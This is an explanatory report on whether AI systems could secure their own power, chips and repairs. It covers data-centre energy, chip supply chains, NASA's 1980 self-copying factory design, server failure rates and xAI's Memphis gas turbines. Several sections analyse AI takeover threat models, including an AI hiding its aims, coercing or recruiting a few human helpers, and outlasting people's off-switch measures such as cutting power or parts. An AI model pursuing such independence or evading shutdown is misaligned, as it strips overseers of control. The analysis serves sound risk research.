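# Could AI systems secure their own energy and hardware?

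## What AI systems depend on, and what self-sufficiency would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that runs mostly on specialised chips in data centres. People make the chips, construct the buildings, generate the electricity and replace whatever breaks. Whether AI systems could eventually do all of this themselves is partly an engineering question, about robots, chip factories and mines, and partly a safety question.

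The safety concern is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes and, in the worst versions, kill everyone. An AI system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and have no one to repair it, so the research group AI Impacts describes such an act as suicide for the AI.

A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, came to a similar point by asking how an AI system might drive humanity extinct through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI system would need four things to succeed: extinction as an objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people to support it. It would need the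 last because society would begin to collapse before extinction was complete, and the system would have to keep running until then.

None of this protects anyone from an AI system that could replace what people supply, so how much people supply matters a good deal.

### From one answer back to the mine

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google metered the machines that serve Gemini, the company's AI assistant. They found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. Accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, used about 58% of that. The ordinary processors and memory that feed them used 25%, idle machines kept ready for a surge or a failure used 10%, and cooling, power conversion and other overheads used 8%. Counting mainly the energy used by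 busy accelerators, as earlier studies often did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model.

An accelerator is useless outside a server. Google designs its own chips, but NVIDIA, the market leader, publishes more about the hardware around them. According to NVIDIA, one rack of its current Vera Rubin system holds 72 accelerators, 36 general-purpose processors and several types of networking chip. Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems* gives a total of about a million parts for the whole system. NVIDIA says the parts come from more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, so roughly that many sites have to keep operating for production of the racks to continue.

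All of that hardware gets hot. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compares the heat from one advanced rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, to the output of 30 gas boilers. Vera Rubin racks carry the heat away in a closed loop of liquid that enters at 45°C, which is warm enough for outdoor coolers to cool the liquid without chillers. This design saves a lot of water, but it still needs pumps, pipes and coolers, and someone to fix them.

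AI systems also need a large and steady supply of electricity. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's supply, and the IEA reports that a large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households. The load from AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

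Power systems also wear out, and spare parts are slow to arrive. An industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, for large power transformers, which raise or lower voltage between power stations, transmission lines and users. pv magazine USA (2026) also reports four-year waits for high-capacity units in the United States, where demand for the transformers that connect generators to the grid rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Some suppliers of switchgear, which isolates faults, are sold out through 2028. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that the manufacturer GE Vernova has a 100-gigawatt backlog of gas turbines. These waits are mostly time spent in queues, so they reflect how little spare capacity the factories have more than how long a transformer takes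 to build.

The accelerators need replacing too. AI Impacts gives them a working life of about five to seven years. At that rate, an AI population would have to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its chips every year to stay the same size.

New chips come from factories called fabs. An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory in an advanced package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. In Epoch AI's model, the finished silicon wafer, which yields dozens of dies, leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging starts about eight weeks before it ships. A packaging failure can waste both the die and the memory. Other companies make the memory, and the IEA expects the current memory shortage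 to last until at least the end of 2027.

The chip supply chain begins with rock, and silicon is plentiful. *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, describes the world's resources as adequate for many decades, though China made almost 80% of silicon materials in 2025. Chipmakers need polysilicon, which is silicon refined to an extreme purity, and this is harder to get. One American plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon because it could not meet its customer's standards and volumes.

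Producers then melt the polysilicon and draw it into ingots, using crucibles made of very pure quartz, though the silicon itself comes from more ordinary rock. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), also for the Geological Survey, lists two American producers of such quartz, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and reports no economic substitute for most uses. China announced large deposits of its own in April 2025, but in early tests that quartz contained 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 at Spruce Pine.

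The parts of the supply chain also depend on each other. Mines and fabs run on electricity, and power stations need chips for their controls, so an AI system could not secure one part and neglect the rest.

### What would count as self-sufficient

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets the most demanding standard. Her essay *Self-sufficient AI* (Planned Obsolescence, January 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems plus their physical infrastructure, including chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. The population must be able to go on copying itself without limit even if all the people died at once. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, but writes that present systems clearly lack the abilities it would need.

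To pass the test, AI systems would have to do three kinds of work. They would have to keep themselves powered by running the power stations and the grid hour by hour. They would have to repair their machines and buildings and eventually replace them, since everything in the chain decays. A population that kept its existing machines going for thirty years and then shut down would fail. The AI systems would also have to expand. At first they might need no new hardware, because they could make their code more efficient and fit more copies onto their existing chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Further growth would then require more quartz, wafers, buildings and power stations, and in the long run new materials and energy sources as the old ones become unsustainable.

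In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "AI production" for everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment and power plants. Together these can be called the AI production stack. It is hard to say where the stack ends and the rest of the economy begins. Clara Collier raised this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her interview with Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee for the magazine *Asterisk*, pointing out that someone has to mine the ores and run the logistics. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over most of these jobs together, much as language models picked up coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. This is a prediction about how automation will go, and it doesn't settle where the boundary lies. Engineers who design self-copying factories face the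 same problem with closure, the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a system can make for itself.

### Knowing how, and having the machines

Cotra's test depends on what has been built and deployed as well as on what AI systems can do. Suppose an AI system could use robots to do every job in a power station, but people still built and maintained the stations by hand because nobody had switched over yet. If everyone died that year, the AI systems might be unable to build robots fast enough to save the grid, although Cotra allows that they might find a cleverer solution.

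In the later Planned Obsolescence post, AI systems first learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. The remaining work is then to install them in enough places and to manufacture enough actuators, the devices that turn a control signal into physical movement. The queue for transformers would delay this second stage, because even AI systems that understood transformers perfectly would still need factories to make them. According to the post, no major sector could currently run without people. If everyone left farming, for example, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle.

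Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would make deployment lag behind capability by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. The industry is lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already automating its own research, and AI companies could buy or build any part of the stack that fell behind. Her argument seems strongest for AI companies and weaker for a quartz mine or a transformer factory, whose owners have less reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists as an open research question whether frictions in places like the chip supply chain could hold deployment well behind capability.

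### Weaker kinds of independence

Several lesser conditions sound like self-sufficiency, and people often run them together.

An AI system might earn money online, pay a cloud company for processing time and keep copies of itself running without its developer's consent. This would free it from a particular owner, which could matter a great deal to anyone trying to shut it down. But it would still depend on the cloud company's technicians to replace failed parts, and its money would be worth something only while there were people to accept it.

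A data centre might generate its own power instead of drawing on the grid. American developers are already planning sites with their own gas-fired power because grid connections take so long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site gas power by 2030. The agency calculates that, to be reliable without the grid, such a site must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs to meet demand. The site would no longer depend on the grid, but it would still need gas that someone else extracts, turbines from the same few manufacturers, and chips from the same fabs.

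A more serious case is an AI population that needs only a few people. Both the number of people and their skills matter. A fab engineer with twenty years of unwritten know-how is hard to replace or to coerce in secret, while someone who wears a camera and an earpiece and follows an AI system's instructions is much easier to find. Cotra and Lee discuss both. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and argues that once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of captives or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

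Only the last condition, needing nobody, meets Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. In January she wrote that AI systems would need it before they killed every last person, but might plausibly seize the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Her claim is narrower than the view Coefficient Giving credits her with, that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable takeover. If she is right, the weaker conditions are dangerous too.

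### How dependence might protect people

People who find the dependence reassuring can have any of three things in mind.

An AI system's dependence on society can deter it from causing a collapse, if it expects that it would then lose its power supply and repairs. AI Impacts points out that this reasoning applies to a system with long-term goals, which has to survive to pursue them.

Dependence could also serve as an off switch. People can disconnect a data centre from the grid, or withhold fuel, spare parts and new chips and let it run down. This does not rely on the AI system's motives, but people must decide to act and be able to.

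AI systems' dependence on people could also give warning of an attempt to end it. An AI system that meant to do without people would first have to build and test replacements for them. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI system practising chip manufacture or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. Fabs and power stations are also large and take years to build, so the signs would appear well before the dependence ended.

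## NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself

The idea of machines that reproduce without human help is much older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann gave it a logical basis after the Second World War. In 1980 a small team at a NASA summer study used his theory to sketch a self-copying factory for the Moon and estimated each part's weight and power needs. The Moon is a useful test case because anything the factory can't make has to arrive by rocket, so its imports are easy to count.

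### Using the instructions twice

One old argument held that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) summarises von Neumann's answer, which was to use one set of instructions in two ways. His machine is surrounded by spare parts. It has a tape of instructions, a constructor that assembles parts, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller that switches between the two. The controller first runs the constructor, which picks up a part, attaches it if it matches the instructions and throws it back if it doesn't. This produces a second machine with a blank tape. The controller then runs the copier, which transfers the instructions to the blank tape without interpreting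 them. Finally, the controller switches the new machine on.

The copier treats the tape as a string of marks, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which avoids the regress. The machine has to both follow the tape and copy it, because copying alone would produce only more tapes, and offspring built without a copy could do nothing. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, following it to make proteins and separately copying it for the daughter cell.

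Von Neumann described this machine only informally. His rigorous proof concerned a pattern on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, that builds a copy of itself in the empty squares nearby. The proof answers the logical objection but leaves the engineering unsolved, because the machine in the sea of parts is supplied with fairly advanced parts. In the NASA team's extreme example, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. Calling a machine self-copying therefore means little without saying what it starts from, and the team wanted to start from lunar soil.

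### A hundred tonnes of machinery

The interest in self-copying came from the time a single factory would need for a very large job. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier NASA working group that imagined making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne factory producing at a steady rate would take 6,000 years, but less than 20 if it first made more factories. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, pressed the participants in the summer study to take the idea seriously, and four of them formed a separate team.

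Their more detailed design was for a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc, and chemical plants would extract metals and other elements from the soil, partly with hydrofluoric acid. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, and assembly robots would put the parts together. The team's mass estimates were wide:

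| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots, which melt soil into a floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The low total leaves out the plant that makes electronics. The team estimated that plant's mass at 3 tonnes in its main table and 7 tonnes in an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. Estimated power demand ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, most of it for chemical processing. The nominal value, 1.7 megawatts, is about a sixtieth of what a large AI data centre draws.

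The team assumed that the seed would make its own mass in new machinery in one working year, and sized the equipment to match. The team's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar night. The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, which seems right.

### Closure and the last few per cent

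The team split closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that falls short on any of them needs help from outside.

Energy closure means generating enough power, in a usable form, to build the next factory as well as run the present one. The seed would do this by making solar cells. For a larger design that needed gigawatts, the team ruled out a nuclear plant as too heavy and too hard to copy. However, Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that machines could build a simple type of reactor, the Magnox, from lunar material.

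Information closure means that the system can direct all the work itself. The team estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone today. Storing the description is easier than working out why a furnace has jammed, and the team allowed that people on Earth might handle such problems by remote control. In that case, the factory would copy its own hardware but depend on people for the information.

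Matter closure begins with the chemical elements. For each one, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. But the soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so if copper made up a thousandth of the machinery, the plant would have to process about 75 kg of soil per kilogram. The element that requires the most soil determines the total, because the plant can extract the others from the same soil.

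The seed used only 18 elements and reached full closure with 45 kg of soil per kilogram of seed. A factory with American industry's mix of 84 elements would need 2,984 kg. Yet in every case the team examined, between 2 and 14 kg was enough for 90% closure. The last few per cent required ten to a thousand times more digging.

Even with every chemical element it needs, the factory still has to make its parts. In the appendix, the team assumed about a million of them, of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team argued that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of these, but never checked this against a parts list, which it thought would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. Each machine added to fill a gap also has parts of its own, which may require further machines. If every part adds an average of m new parts to the list, the list stays finite only if m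 is below one, and it grows to 1/(1 − m) times its original length. The list doubles if m is 0.5 and grows tenfold if m is 0.9.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes nearly full closure as vastly easier than full closure, because making chips takes heavy, advanced equipment that would absorb much of the factory's effort each time it copied itself. Studies before the 1980 design had found that space factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90% to 96% closure. NASA's team borrowed the name "vitamin parts" for the remaining 4% to 10%, which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light but hard to make, and the team thought it might well be cheaper to ship them from Earth.

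The baseline seed in the 1980 design was supposed to make all of its own components. However, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes the design as having only 80% closure, with a fifth of each new factory's mass coming from Earth.

Small imports per factory add up quickly as the factories multiply. Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure by mass, so that each copy needs 4 tonnes from Earth. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 copies have used 4,092 tonnes of imports, about forty times the mass of the original factory. Half of that goes on the last doubling. If deliveries stay fixed at 4 tonnes a year, only one copy can be added each year, however many factories there are, and exponential growth becomes linear. If deliveries stop, growth stops too, and the existing factories run until their imported parts wear out.

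Measuring closure by mass also makes 96% sound closer to independence than it is, because extra steel can't replace a missing chip. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlement, therefore sets separate conditions for classes of goods such as actuators, electronics and drugs, so that a surplus in one class can't hide a shortage in another.

### What people have built since

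NASA never built the factory. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. The team had proposed to work up to the factory in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts. In the second, it would also make other products. In the third, it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth it would start from ore.

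Engineers have managed versions of the first phase. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) mentions a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself from prepared subsystems in 135 seconds. The team's own project, a 3D printer also called RepRap, attempts some of the third phase. It lays down melted plastic in layers and can print many of the parts for another printer. In 2008 a RepRap at the University of Bath made the plastic parts for a second one, which worked as well as the first and printed a part for itself.

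People still had to buy the other components and put the machine together. RepRap made 48% of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% including them. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) thought that design changes could raise the 48% to 67%, and that new print heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer could raise it to 94%. The remaining parts would include motors, cable, solenoids, a heating element and some of the electronics. Electronics were also among NASA's vitamin parts. RepRap's undated *About* page gives 70% for the latest model, again without nuts and bolts. The project expects future versions to make their own circuitry, though not the chips.

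Perhaps more telling, hardly anyone uses RepRaps to make RepRaps. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) calls the share of owners who do "infinitesimal", because a factory can make printers far more cheaply than a hobbyist can print them one at a time. While people are around to run factories and ship parts, there is little commercial reason to pursue closure for its own sake. Jones and colleagues designed RepRap to depend on people, much as a flower depends on bees, and wrote that no one had yet made a machine that copies itself from raw materials without assistance.

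Space engineers have a better reason to want closure, since their imports are so expensive. Metzger and colleagues propose starting with machinery that can't copy itself and improving it over about 20 years and several generations. The first machines on the Moon would make cruder ones, at roughly the level of the 1700s, and later generations would work back up to modern technology. Earth would at first supply complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, until the lunar industry could build its own chipmaking equipment. In their model, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology. Their argument also depends heavily on the assumption that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which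 print the patterns on chips, as easily as people do.

NASA's team pointed out that the human economy, with people running it, is already an industrial system that makes all of its own machines. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### The biological route

Living things show that a self-copying system can be microscopic. According to Jones and colleagues, a few microbes that live in rock can survive alone in an essentially mineral environment and copy themselves using what they find there. Cells consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and they need no separate factory for their most complicated parts. But closure always depends on the surroundings. NASA's team calculated that supplying the elements in a human body would take more than 100,000 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of body mass.

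AI systems might therefore reach self-sufficiency without large numbers of robots. In their interview, Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which superintelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Cotra thinks this could happen before AI systems reach self-sufficiency through robots, and finds it hard to justify giving it a very low probability. The AI systems would still need people or capable robots to do the laboratory work.

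Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast automated industry could grow, treats nanotechnology as the last of three stages, after AI-directed human labour and fully autonomous robot factories. It argues that small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their mass and so can take in material faster.

Forethought estimated how fast such machines might multiply by looking at animals and microbes. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up to complex machinery. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot populations could eventually double. It suggests that the replicators might have something like an instinct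 to stop copying at some point and build larger machines, or might take instructions from AI systems.

These doubling times show that physics allows fast self-copying in good conditions, but they give little idea of how hard it would be to engineer. Flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, which have already done much of the difficult chemistry, rather as von Neumann's machine is surrounded by ready-made parts. They also don't have to build power stations or chips.

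Lee replied to Cotra that human tissue repairs itself, and that he doesn't think anyone knows how to make anything like it by traditional manufacturing. He pointed out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks clever enough AI systems would probably work out a biological approach, but that it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks much of their disagreement is about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover radically new technology.

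## Data centres without staff or grid: Microsoft's sealed servers and xAI's Memphis site

NASA never built its self-copying factory, but companies have tried two smaller tasks such a system would have to do. Microsoft ran servers for two years without anyone touching them, and xAI powers a large AI data centre with its own gas turbines. Neither project made new hardware, but they give some idea of how long computers last without repairs and what a site still needs once it generates its own electricity.

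### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's experiment, Project Natick, grew out of a 2013 proposal by an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. After a trial with a single rack off California, the team lowered a steel cylinder to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018. According to Microsoft, the cylinder was about the size of a shipping container and held 864 servers, which drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid. The team filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, and seawater carried away the heat. They designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance, but pulled it up in July 2020.

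Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that the vessel was unattended for 25 months and eight days, and that six of its 855 servers (0.7%) failed, compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in an ordinary data centre on land. The underwater failure rate was about an eighth of the rate on land. Although the failures are few, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the two groups were equally reliable.

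The cause is less certain. Microsoft suggested two main reasons: nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to jostle the equipment. Steady temperatures may also have helped. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. If jostling matters a lot, data-centre staff cause some of the failures they repair.

Microsoft did not repair the servers that failed, but took them offline and left the others running. This works well when failures are rare and no single server matters. A two-year test would catch early faults but miss much of the wear that comes later, and Microsoft expected the computers to last only about five years anyway. Nobody worked inside the vessel, but people on shore still ran the grid, the network and the software.

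In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, told Data Center Dynamics that Natick had worked and that the company was now more focused. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports a widely suggested reason for ending it, that sealed hardware is hard to service, upgrade and replace. The project's leader had earlier dismissed that concern. But new generations of GPUs, the most common type of accelerator, arrive every 12 to 18 months, so the hardware in a container sealed for three to five years would soon be out of date. This is a good reason for a cloud company to avoid sealed containers, though it would matter much less to AI systems whose only goal was to keep running.

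### Why AI clusters break more often

Natick had no GPUs. Its servers drew less than 300 watts each on average, while a single H100, the NVIDIA GPU that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, draws about 700 watts. A training cluster also links thousands of GPUs with cables and optical connectors, which also develop faults.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 language models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, the GPUs' fast memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Training is unusually fragile because the GPUs work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all.

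Meta has since reduced the rate of interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the leading cause, fell to fourth place after Meta fixed specific problems and isolated faulty units more aggressively. The fast memory now causes the most interruptions, at 23%. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

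Larger clusters cancel out some of the progress. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and can take 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups, so the other groups keep training while one restarts.

Many interruptions leave no lasting damage. *Leto* cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes fixed 73%. For an AI system with no repair staff, the number of machines that stay broken matters more than the number of interruptions.

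Published failure rates for AI hardware vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs of a much older type lost eight, or 6.25%, in a year. The cluster also had 50 incidents that mostly needed only a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. At those rates, if nobody repaired anything, between a fifth and nearly half of the machines would be out of action within a year. Some of the gap between the two sources probably comes from what each counts as a failure, but both rates are far above Natick's, which was about a third of 1% a year.

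Keeping finished models running is easier than training new ones. A copy of a model usually occupies a small part of a data centre, so a failed GPU stops only one copy. An AI population that had stopped training could therefore shrink gradually as its chips failed. *ReviveMoE* addresses the harder case of models so large that they are spread over many accelerators, and presents a way to recover quickly without waiting for the failed hardware to return to service.

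### What the staff do

Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times. Automation handled the other interruptions, mostly by finding the faulty server, removing it from the job and restarting on healthy ones. The data centre still needs people to repair the faulty servers, because without repairs the supply of healthy ones runs down.

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 150 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would hold about 67,000 H100s. If those GPUs failed at the same rate as the second-hand ones, someone would have to replace about 11 a day.

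Much of the other work is simple but fiddly. Technicians unplug and reconnect optical connectors, clean dust off fibre-optic cables, and replace failed links. Teague and colleagues consider this hands-on work the most serious obstacle to training a large model underwater. They think a government could overcome it with spare links and machines, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

Diagnosing a fault can take longer than fixing it. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a case in which about 3% of the network cards Meta had designed stopped their servers from starting up over the network. The cause was a small bug in the card's start-up software, which couldn't handle large packets of data, but Meta's engineers took three weeks to find it because they had no way to record what the servers were receiving. They then found that installing the fix required the same start-up process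 that was failing. Recovery took six weeks in all. Current AI systems are strong at software, so they may find this kind of diagnosis easier to take over than work on the cables.

Meta has been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to tbreak's summary of reporting by WIRED. It is also evaluating a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on, and ABB machines in Ohio that reseat components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* adds that the cabling robots work under human supervision. The machines are slower than technicians, spend time recharging, struggle with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors and guide them between buildings. The camera on an older inventory robot can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

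A much simpler robot is already in regular use, a sort of finger that presses a computer's power button when a remote operator asks (Bai 2026, *Meta prova i robot nei data center*). One technician told WIRED that the robots in testing could take over up to 80% of some people's workload if the trials succeed. This is one worker's guess, and the remaining 20% presumably includes the jobs that are difficult for robots.

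Engineers can also make the robot's job easier by redesigning data centres, since existing ones were built for human hands. SoftBank (2025) developed a server rack with no cables, so that a robot can install or replace a server by pushing it into place. I-beams, doors and floors could in principle be redesigned for robots too, and robots in such a data centre might need much less dexterity than Meta is now trying to give its own.

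### From the generator to the chip

All of these repairs depend on the power staying on. In a gas plant, burning gas spins a turbine, which drives a generator. The electricity passes through transformers and switchgear to the data centre. If the supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and carry the load until diesel generators start. Power supplies in the racks turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. The chip turns nearly all of this energy into heat, so if the cooling pumps stop, a dense AI rack can overheat within minutes even if it still has power.

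A dead GPU usually takes one server offline, while a power fault can stop the whole site. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports several power events that made an entire fleet of machines unusable. Diesel backup also runs out quickly without deliveries. A 100-megawatt site would burn about 600,000 litres a day, assuming four kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre.

Sudden swings in demand from AI servers are also harder to handle off the grid. During the training of Llama 3, these swings reached tens of megawatts. A large grid can absorb some of that, but a few turbines on their own can't change their output so quickly, so an isolated site relies more on its batteries.

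### xAI's turbines at Memphis

xAI, an AI company that SpaceX now owns, has two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It didn't wait for the grid to supply all the power they needed. International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports, citing the Southern Environmental Law Center, that Colossus 1 began operating in June 2024 with as many as 35 gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits. xAI also installed large Tesla batteries there. It removed the unpermitted turbines after the law centre gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue.

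For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* describes a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, brought in April 2026. The complaint says that xAI installed turbines in less than five months, between 1 August and 18 December 2025, and that by April at least 27 were on site, with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity. That is enough to power several data centres of the size the IEA calls large.

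xAI managed this speed partly by using turbines that sit on trailers. Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote in July 2025 that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary", and xAI argued that they therefore needed no permit. An Oak Ridge report, which The Vanguard USA cites, puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. Small units on trailers avoid that queue, though they generally get less electricity from each unit of gas.

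The site has kept growing. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that regulators' emails showed 59 turbines without permits. Mississippi had separately approved 41 permanent turbines in March. If the 59 are about the same size as the 27 in the complaint, their combined capacity is roughly 1.1 gigawatts.

On 30 October the judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the NAACP's case, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the court has made no finding on this.

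The dispute bears on two ways dependence might protect people. Power plants are supposed to be hard to hide, and local groups did notice this one, but the public count of its turbines was wrong by about half for months. The law is also a slow way to shut a plant down. More than a year after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, the parties were still arguing over whether the case could go ahead. A company's lawyers caused that delay without a scheming AI system being involved, though officials could presumably act faster in an emergency.

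### What on-site gas still needs

The Memphis turbines let xAI operate without waiting for a grid connection, but they run on gas that arrives by pipeline. At 35% efficiency, 495 megawatts of turbines running at full power would burn more than three million cubic metres of gas a day. No site stores gas on that scale, so the turbines would soon stop if the pipeline stopped delivering. The pipeline relies on compressor stations, processing plants and wells, and someone has to keep drilling new wells as the old ones run down.

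The turbines need mechanics too. Their blades spin in very hot gas, and operators typically overhaul the hottest parts after roughly three years of continuous running. Replacement blades come from a few specialist foundries that also supply aircraft engine makers. Spare turbines would delay the need for overhauls and new blades but not remove it.

Building such a site also takes a lot of skilled labour. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American policy research institute CSIS, estimates about five person-years of skilled work for each megawatt of new data centre and six for each megawatt of generation. A 100-megawatt site with its own 100 megawatts of generation would need about 1,100 person-years, including 180,000 hours of electricians' time on the data centre alone. Robots already do a little of this work. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes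 a robot from the toolmaker DeWalt that drilled holes in floors ten times as fast as people and made almost no errors, though this is one of the more repetitive jobs on a building site.

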